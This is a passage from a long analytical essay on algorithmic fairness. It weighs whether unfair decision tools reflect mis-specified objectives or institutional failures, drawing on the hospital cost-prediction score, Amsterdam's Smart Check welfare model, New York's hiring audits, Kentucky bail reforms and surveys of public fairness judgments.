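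Within each group, the best rule is still to detain the riskiest people. Suppose a court detains someone with a 20% risk while releasing two people from the same group with risks of 60% each. Releasing the first person removes 0.8 expected false positives, and detaining the other two adds 0.4 each. The false positive rate stays the same, but the court expects to prevent 1.2 crimes instead of 0.2. The proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumes that risks vary smoothly. When many people have the same score, as in the earlier two-group example, the court may need a lottery.

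The derivation is the best formal argument for the misspecification thesis. A requirement that seems to concern only equality leads to the same decisions as an objective that penalizes detaining a harmless person by 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Few people would defend those numbers if a court announced them. A defender of equal false positive rates could reply that the constraint expresses a right, which differs from a penalty in an objective even if both lead to the same decisions. The distinction is reasonable, but the defender must still explain to the person jailed in group B why they would be free with the same risk in group A.

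A constraint can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal records to commit a violent crime, so a tool barred from considering gender can overestimate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin, among other places, uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Constraints on group averages can cause a different problem. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds the rules that best combine the decision-maker's goals with fairness measures based on each group's average benefit. These rules again use cut-offs that differ by group, but some of the cut-offs are upper limits, above which people are refused. A bank following such a rule might lend to a group's weaker applicants while refusing its stronger ones, because the measure counts only the group's average.

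Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer to correct the label, estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. They accept exceptions, such as when different lending standards might improve the long-run distribution of wealth, or when a diverse student body might benefit every student. In both cases, the simple formula omits a benefit, and adding it to the objective justifies the different standards without a separate fairness criterion.

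### Whose objective?

Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most fairness criteria protect the interests of the decision-maker. In one example, a company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will contribute most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because the algorithm rates one as more likely to have children and the other as more likely to look after elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside normal hours. An economist concludes that the algorithm is not biased, since it maximises profits. In another example, a university uses different cut-offs to admit more students from under-represented groups, and an auditor finds the university's algorithm biased against a white applicant. Both experts define bias as a departure from a goal the institution chose, whether profit or high grades.

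In the formal version of the argument, an employer wants to hire people whose contribution to profits, M, is greater than their wage. If it knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and the people it hires from one group contribute more on average than those it hires from another, it could increase profits by hiring more people from the first group and fewer from the second. Equal average contributions are therefore a sign that the employer is maximising profits, yet economists use them as a test for discrimination. When M is either 0 or 1, this test is predictive parity.

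Kasy also proves that predictive parity and equal error rates both nearly hold when profits are close to those of an employer who could see everyone's true M. This guarantee is too weak to matter for ordinary tools. Suppose the tool in the two-group example selects job applicants, with high scores for those likely to be productive, and the wage is half of what a productive worker contributes. The tool is wrong about 20% of applicants. Under Kasy's formula, the upper limit on the gap between the groups' false positive rates is then 139 percentage points, but no gap can exceed 100. To guarantee a gap of less than ten points, the tool would have to be wrong about fewer than 1.5% of applicants.

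An employer who maximises profits with imperfect information can therefore have very unequal error rates, and equalising them usually reduces profits. This makes Kasy's charge more convincing against predictive parity than against equalised odds, but a weaker form applies to both. Equalised odds requires equal treatment of people with the same M, but the employer decides what M means. If the company counts evening availability as merit, equalised odds does not protect the two employees from that choice.

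Demographic parity is an exception because it does not mention M, but it still falls short of equal welfare. A group that starts out worse off stays worse off even if the company hires the same share of each group. Kasy would instead judge an algorithm by how it affects the welfare of the people it makes decisions about, usually giving more weight to those who have least. That replaces one objective with another, and someone must still decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and whether the company's profits deserve any weight. Kasy's complaint belongs on LaCroix's third axis because it is about whose interests the objective serves.

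### When a fairness measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that fairness measures are especially vulnerable to this. In its example, a model decides who gets preventive treatment for a deadly disease. The disease is equally common in two groups, but people in one group more often have no symptoms, so the model finds fewer of their cases. A demographic parity check would correctly flag a problem. But if the hospital enforces parity, doctors must treat more people in that group without knowing which of them are ill, and the treatment has severe side effects.

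The same repair can work well in another setting. Suppose biased managers score every member of a group five points too low in appraisals, and a company uses those scores to choose whom to interview. Lowering the cut-off by five points for that group corrects the error exactly. Whether the repair helps depends on how the bias arose, which the measure does not capture.

When a model is less accurate for one group, equalising error rates by lottery makes decisions about the other group worse without improving decisions about the first. In medical testing, this harms some patients and helps nobody. In hiring, where interview places are limited, wrongly rejecting a candidate from the advantaged group gives someone else a chance. Weerts and colleagues think that past injustice might sometimes justify this, although a lottery makes it harder to give the rejected candidate a reason.

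A defender of the statistical thesis can resist some of this argument, because Goodhart's law applies to measures that stand in for something else. If fairness required equal error rates for their own sake, a tool that equalized them by lottery would achieve part of what matters, though it would sacrifice a lot to do so. The examples are a problem mainly for people who value the criteria because they expect them to lead to better treatment, but that includes most people who use the criteria.

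In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) suggest optimising several conflicting criteria at once. They argue that each represents a moral view that some people hold, and that a model has less room to exploit the quirks of one measure if it must also do well on others. They give little evidence of a practical benefit for fairness. One of their main results is about software that identifies objects in pictures of rooms and estimates how far away they are. A designer who combines several criteria must also give each one a weight, and choosing those weights still involves a moral choice between the criteria.

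### Does "misalignment" explain unfairness?

Intent alignment concerns only whether a system does what its operator wants. The bank that scored applicants by postcode to turn away Black borrowers got what it wanted, so the fault lies with the bank and not with the tool's intent alignment. Intent alignment does cover honest mistakes, such as when a county wants to forecast crime but unknowingly buys a tool that forecasts arrests. But it excludes all deliberate unfairness by operators, which may be the worst kind.

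Supporters of the misspecification thesis can answer that alignment should include the values of everyone affected. But most people in a county might share a prejudice, and a tool that followed their wishes would be aligned with society and still unfair. Gabriel and Ghazavi themselves ask what designers should do when a whole society is mistaken. Supporters could reply that a tool should follow the values it *ought* to serve. But fairness is one of those values, so every unfair tool would be misaligned by definition, and the thesis wouldn't explain what makes it unfair.

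Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar complaint about the word "misalignment" in general. If people infer from a bad result that a system was misaligned, the word becomes a label for any failure. Courts avoid this kind of hindsight in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Großmann argues that alignment should likewise mean agreement with a target specified in advance.

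Specifying the target can be just as controversial as judging the result. Großmann's example is a method for removing gender bias from language software. Its designers removed the association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. They had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning, and they could not settle that by measuring bias.

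These objections defeat the claim that misalignment explains what unfairness is. They count less against the practical claim that examining the specification helps people find where a tool went wrong. Evidence could refute "the label counts arrests, and the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct" or "the court set c without considering that detainees lose their homes". Each of these claims identifies a particular fault and suggests a remedy, whereas "COMPAS is misaligned" does neither.

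### Uncertain objectives, fair processes and governance

One reply to the objections is to stop assuming that a complete objective exists. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy several principles at once that most people find compelling. The proofs produce a cycle in which each option must be better than the one before and the first must be better than the last. Eckersley expects similar conflicts wherever goals compete, and says that some systems, including those for criminal risk assessment, should not have a fixed objective.

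A judge could reach such a cycle by small steps. In the two-group example, the calibrated tool made 400 mistakes, and the lottery that equalised error rates made about 536. Ten equal steps from the tool to the lottery would each add about 14 mistakes and close a tenth of the gap in error rates. The judge might consider every step an improvement and still think the lottery is worse than the original tool, but no consistent ranking can include all of those judgments.

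Eckersley proposes letting the system treat some pairs of options as impossible to compare. He proves that it must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open, because if it left only one open, the others, taken in order, would imply an answer to it. He also considers objectives that express degrees of confidence, such as a 70% chance that one option is better. He argues that learning the objective from people's choices would not avoid the problem, because those choices would contain the same conflicts.

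The proof does not apply directly to the fairness theorems, because a court can rank scores consistently by giving each violation a weight, even if no available score meets every criterion. Eckersley's argument is relevant only to people whose views about fairness form a cycle, or who cannot say how to weigh one violation against another. For pairs of options that the system cannot compare, Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a better option or doing nothing, but admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is hardly possible in a bail hearing, because the defendant must be either detained or released.

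Gabriel (2025) argues in *A Matter of Principle?*, and in a paper with Geoff Keeling, that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process. He objects that intent alignment gives too little guidance when a system affects many parties, and that it offers the wrong kind of justification, because the people affected are owed reasons they could accept despite their different values. On this account, the bank's tool is misaligned even though it does what the bank wants, because nobody justified it to the applicants it refuses.

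This answers the objection about intent, but it reverses the order of explanation. Gabriel and Keeling use fairness to define alignment, so they cannot also use alignment to define fairness. The definitions are not circular if the fairness of a process is different from the fairness of its results, but then the two can conflict. Defendants, victims and taxpayers might all have an equal say and still choose a criterion that treats some defendants unjustly. Großmann agrees that a fair process is a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but says the proposal moves the problem to defining the process. That can still be progress, because people who will never agree about c may agree that defendants should have a voice in setting it.

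No current training method clearly provides such a process. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives us enough reason to think a system's moral judgments are correct, or makes it politically legitimate enough to act on them.

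LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance. A system may be aligned with its owner and misaligned with the people it affects, so the useful question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Institutions have to keep answering that question by setting objectives, checking results and giving affected communities a way to challenge both. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reach a related conclusion from a review of 310 articles. They criticise reducing fairness to one mathematical expression that a designer adds to an algorithm as a constraint or as part of its objective. They argue that fair results depend on the organisation as well as the software. Osoba and colleagues likewise say that the goal is a fair system of people and tools, and that perfecting each tool separately will not ensure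 it.

This comes close to the institutional thesis but differs from it. Suppose a county holds public hearings, publishes its tool's errors and lets defence lawyers challenge the value of c, but the tool still learns from distorted arrest records. LaCroix can say that the tool is misaligned with the defendants, whereas a strict defender of the institutional thesis would say that only the county can be unfair to them.

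## What happened in deployed systems

Attempts to repair a real system can show what was wrong with it. If a tool becomes fairer when its developers change only the label, the old label was at least part of the problem. If people complain that a tool is unfair even though it works exactly as its developers intended, the cause may lie in the institution that uses it.

### A health score that predicted costs

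Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. They choose these patients partly by using commercial risk scores, which by industry estimates cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later medical records. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

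The tool did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The tool was trained to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, and its scores were roughly calibrated for cost across the two races. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so an accurate forecast of costs tended to rank them below white patients who were just as ill. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poverty can make it hard to get to a clinic even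 with insurance, and distrust or discrimination can reduce the care that Black patients seek or receive.

Comparing selection rates alone would have missed the tool's bias against Black patients, and might even have suggested that it favoured them. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

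They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

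Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The share stayed below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The tool's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

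Doctors corrected very little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, and chance could easily explain the difference. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

This is strong evidence for the misspecification thesis, because changing the label removed most of the disparity without any change to the inputs or the training method. A defender of the statistical thesis could correctly point out that the researchers found the problem with a form of calibration, by comparing how ill people with the same score were. But the definition of calibration does not specify which outcome to compare, and the researchers chose illness over cost because the programme exists to manage illness. The manufacturer's choice of cost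 was understandable, since hospitals also hoped to save money, and a hospital that cared only about savings could still defend the original score.

The new label also has weaknesses. The study assumed, as hospitals do, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. A diagnosis, like a bill, usually exists only if someone has seen a doctor, so a count of illnesses may still understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

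### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam's label was harder to check, because the city had no measure as concrete as blood pressure to compare it with. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations of applicants. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a higher proportion of them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened, based on tests that the newsroom designed and the city ran on its confidential data.

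The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, labeled by whether staff had found the application "investigation-worthy". The city admitted this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

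The city defined a fair model as one that wrongly flagged the same share of each group, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Unlike the false positive rate, this measure divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating. Figures from Lighthouse Reports for the first version of the model show that this difference matters.

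| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not need investigating, they were 70% more likely. In the last row, the bias appears to run against Dutch applicants instead. The city's measure shows a smaller gap than the false positive rate because staff had found about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants investigation-worthy and 47% of the Dutch ones, so fewer non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%,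 as its definition required, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. Someone concerned with the burden on whole communities might accept that difference, but the non-Dutch applicant would have good reason to object.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

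To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of each past case in training. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label in the data, and the model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, widened, and so did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. But reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants.

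In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off for flagging was too low, which the city could have fixed, but says the reversed bias is harder to explain.

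Chance may be part of the explanation. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men from groups of equal size, the gap would have been 22%, but a model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The new applicants may also have differed from the old ones, and a single pilot cannot separate these causes. A project overview from Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable to the model than the journalists are, reporting that it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

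The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equal error rates would not have answered this objection, and the city went ahead despite it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of people on benefits.

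In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. By then Amsterdam had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. After holding the software to a strict fairness criterion, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had also found biased, and left the way they worked largely unchanged.

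### What New York's hiring audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and publish the results. The audit's central figure is a ratio of selection rates. If a tool selects 25% of women and 20% of men, the ratio for men is 0.8. That just satisfies the 80% rule, a federal guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*).

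Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. This does not prove that the others broke the law, since some may not use a tool the law covers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it leaves key terms unclear. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits.

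Even with full compliance, applicants would not learn most of what they might want to know. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large pool, and so could the tool at Fleisher's imaginary college, which used random selection only for Black applicants. The ratio can also mislead, as it would have with the hospital score. White patients qualified at about 63% of the rate of Black patients, so under the 80% rule an auditor would have suspected discrimination against white patients, even though the tool was passing over sick Black patients.

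Some hiring tools may be little better than random. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its tool predicts job performance, though many advertise that they have passed bias audits. Some tools score applicants on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which analyses video interviews, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. One poor result does not show that all such tools are useless, but employers and applicants cannot tell from a published audit ratio whether a tool works.

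Like demographic parity, the ratio needs no label, so biased performance reviews cannot hide a low selection rate for women. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool after finding that it was biased against women, and comparing selection rates might well expose a fault like that. The ratio is useful as a warning, as long as employers do not treat a good result as proof that a tool is fair.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

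Narayanan thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of statistic. He calls co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning an exercise in disillusionment, and he now argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error. Researchers can measure an algorithm's statistical properties, but in his view these have little to do with what happens to people. The fairness of the whole process that produces a decision matters a great deal, but nobody can assess it by examining the algorithm alone.

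Narayanan's best evidence is from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after courts introduced a risk assessment for bail. He quotes research by Megan Stevenson, which found that the tool was no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded to it by relaxing bail more than judges in mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. Testing the scores could not have revealed the disparity, because it came from differences in how judges across counties responded to the tool.

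Narayanan accepts that campaigns against biased algorithms have sometimes worked. Besides Amazon's CV tool, he mentions changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a British police tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. But he considers such cases rare, and gives three reasons why harms have persisted elsewhere. Sometimes the disparity is a symptom of a failing institution. Sometimes people have no way to challenge a decision, as when the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. And sometimes the public disagrees about what would be fair. In 2016, for instance, Amazon chose areas for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in those areas. Narayanan considers this unjust, but he thinks democratic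 politics, not scholarship, should settle how far a company must make up for centuries of racial inequality.

He relies on cases that became public, usually because journalists or campaigners exposed a failure. These cases cannot show how often statistical tests prevent harm, since a company that finds and corrects a biased label before launch has no reason to announce it. His list of successes also leaves out the hospital score, where measuring a racial gap led researchers directly to a repair. The hospital case is consistent with his view of statistics, because he accepts them in his textbook as diagnostic tools and objects only to using them as constraints. But it counts against the claim that an algorithm's statistics have at most a "nebulous" relationship with outcomes, because when a hospital automatically puts forward everyone above a cut-off, the score largely determines who gets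 considered.

### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes a similar complaint but gives a fuller account of what to do instead. Green distinguishes *formal* fairness, which concerns only whether like cases are treated alike at the moment of decision, from *substantive* fairness, which also concerns how people came to be in different positions and how the decision will affect them. Green's main example is a bail tool that predicts reoffending perfectly. The impossibility theorems allow such a tool to satisfy both calibration and equalised odds. But if past and present discrimination has left Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, using the tool would still mean jailing a larger share of Black defendants. Green argues that this would punish Black communities for conditions that others unjustly imposed on them, while making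 the process look fair.

Green recommends reforms that reduce either the inequality that exists before a decision or the harm that follows an unfavourable one. Better schools, welfare and housing could reduce the inequality, and all three have been found to reduce crime. To reduce the harm, courts could jail fewer people before trial or respond to high risk with support. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can still help, for instance by finding people whose criminal records the state should clear. Green thinks ordinary fairness criteria are appropriate where neither the disparity nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy.

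These reforms avoid the impossibility theorems without refuting them. The criteria would no longer conflict if Black and white defendants reoffended equally often. Jailing fewer people would leave the conflict in place but reduce the harm it does. Until either happens, a judge using an imperfect score to decide whether to release or detain a defendant faces the same choice as before. Replacing punishment with help does not remove the problem either, since the hospital score was used to choose who received extra care and still treated Black patients unfairly.

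### Which failures were misspecifications?

The misspecification thesis explains part of nearly every case, but how much it explains varies.

| Case | What a better specification could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital score | The label, from cost to illness | Unequal access to care |
| Smart Check | The label, the cut-off and the measure of fairness | Intrusive investigations and distrust of applicants |
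| Hiring tools | A label that reflects job performance | Having to perform for a machine to get a low-paid job |
| Amazon delivery | The weight given to equal access | Disagreement about what Amazon owes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The number of false accusations | No effective way to appeal |
| Kentucky bail | Very little | Judges who respond differently to the same scores |
| Green's perfect bail tool | The weight given to the harm of detention | The causes of unequal risk |

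"Specification" is more useful as a term if it covers only the instructions given to a system. On that meaning, Kentucky's unequal results and the Dutch parents' lack of an effective appeal were failures of institutions. Supporters of the thesis could try to claim the right-hand column as well by arguing that a complete specification would include a right to appeal, training for judges and a decision about whether to use a tool at all. But that specification would describe an entire court or welfare office, and the thesis would then differ from the institutional thesis only in vocabulary.

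The hospital score is equally hard to explain under a strict version of the institutional thesis. The new labels changed who would qualify, while the hospital, its doctors and its programme stayed the same. Defenders of the thesis can attribute the unfairness to the people who chose the original label, but if they refuse to call the old score unfair, they still need another word for what the new label improved.

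Arguments about whether to use a tool can turn into arguments about its settings. Narayanan notes that jailing people for crimes they might commit is controversial even when it affects every race equally. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. In the court's formula, the cost of detention, c, would be so high that the court should release everyone the tool assesses. This result would satisfy many opponents of preventive detention, but not those who believe the state has no right to jail people for predicted crimes, whatever the harms and benefits.

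Narayanan also argues that specifying values correctly in advance is difficult in practice. He cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and learn how much of one they would give up for the other only by comparing actual policies. An algorithm, however, must be given an explicit objective before anyone has seen its results, and whoever builds it often chooses that objective. Narayanan thinks this has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have prioritized the total benefit from the available organs over other ideas of who deserves one, with little public debate. He suggests that officials set goals while a model is being built and tested, so they can see whom each version would select before they commit to an objective.

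## Surveys of what people judge fair

Officials who set a tool's objective could ask people what they consider fair. If fairness is a value the tool should be aligned with, people's judgments are evidence about what it should aim for. Most researchers who have collected such judgments paid Americans online to compare hypothetical algorithms.

### Which criterion do people choose?

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred people's fairness criteria from their choices. They recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 to judge predictions of crime and 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, gender and actual outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program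 picked the next question to distinguish between four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. In simulations, about 20 questions were enough to identify a person's criterion, compared with at least 600 when questions were chosen at random.

Demographic parity clearly fitted the answers of 80% of participants in the crime study and 73% in the cancer study. No other criterion fitted more than 4%. Srivastava and colleagues had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Demographic parity may have fitted more often because it is the easiest of the four criteria to check by eye. When the researchers showed smaller groups the gaps on all four, it still fitted the answers of 17 of 20 people for crime but only nine of 20 for cancer. One participant asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?",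 but participants never had to say how much accuracy they would give up for equal flagging rates.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, which asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two flawed bail models. In one comparison, the first model had a false positive rate of 35% for both races but was 79% accurate for one race and 53% accurate for the other. The second was 61% accurate for both, but its false positive rates were 45% and 24%. More than half of participants preferred equal false positive rates, and fewer than a fifth preferred equal accuracy. However, if the two groups are the same size, the first model is also more accurate overall (66% against 61%), so some people may have chosen it for that reason.

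Participants also preferred the model with equal false positive rates to the one with equal bail rates, by 47% to 16%, when each model's unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants. They had no clear preference when the unequal rates disadvantaged Black defendants. In nine of the study's 12 comparisons, neither model had a significant lead, and at least 24% of participants favoured each model.

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social work students, most with experience in the job, and four parents for about 90 minutes each. Participants explored simulated data based on a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For each of five characteristics, such as the family's race, they said whether a fair tool should have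 equal error rates across groups (equalised odds), flag equal shares of each group (demographic parity) or ignore the characteristic. They endorsed equalised odds 67% of the time, demographic parity 43% and ignoring the characteristic 42%.

These figures add up to more than 100% because people could endorse several criteria. For race, eight of the 12 wanted equal error rates and six wanted equal flagging rates, so at least two wanted both, which no useful tool can provide if base rates differ by race. Half of the participants wanted the tool to ignore race, but only two wanted it to ignore a child's age. One participant explained that children who cannot yet talk are at higher risk.

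*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 200 and 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers, on dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Participants rated how fair it would be to give everything to the better borrower, split the money equally or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives about $31,800 to the better borrower and $18,200 to the other. People generally rated this split the fairest, though in the first experiment it had no clear lead over giving everything to the better borrower when the rates were very different. The paper calls the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it is unrelated to calibration within groups. The rule only works for something that can be divided, so it can't be applied to a yes-or-no decision such as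 whether to detain a defendant.

The answers also vary between countries. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants chose one of four fairness criteria for hiring, an employee award and a school art prize. Equalised odds was the most popular choice in China, and equal opportunity was the most popular in Japan and the United States. French participants most often chose to select the same number of people from each group, regardless of how many had applied. Between 30% and 40% of people in each country chose the same criterion in all three settings, compared with about 6% expected from random choice. Many people therefore seem to have a stable preference across these settings.

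People who can choose from a wider range of criteria agree even less. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without technical training ranked fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. One put equal opportunity first, one put equalised odds first, and none put demographic parity first. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, 2026), 18 people described fairness in credit rating in their own words and gave many different criteria, some about results and others about how the model reached them. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) surveyed 576 people about the information COMPAS uses, and a majority judged half of the inputs unfair for bail decisions, an objection that equalising error rates would not address.

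Some people prefer not to use an algorithm at all. In eight of the 12 comparisons by Harrison and colleagues, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model, most often because a judge can consider each case individually. This preference may depend on beliefs about who makes better decisions. Bansak and Paulson also found that people preferred humans on average when they surveyed about 9,000 Americans for *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*. They traced this preference to people who expected humans to perform better in practice, though a roughly equal number expected the opposite. Both groups wanted much the same performance from the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm.

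### How much accuracy will people give up?

In a separate question, Srivastava and colleagues offered people three algorithms for screening patients. The most accurate was right about 99% of men and 89% of women, the most equal was right about 86% of both, and the third fell in between. People gave more weight to accuracy when the disease was skin cancer than when it was flu. They also gave it more weight when a prediction about crime would determine time in jail than when it would determine the amount of bail.

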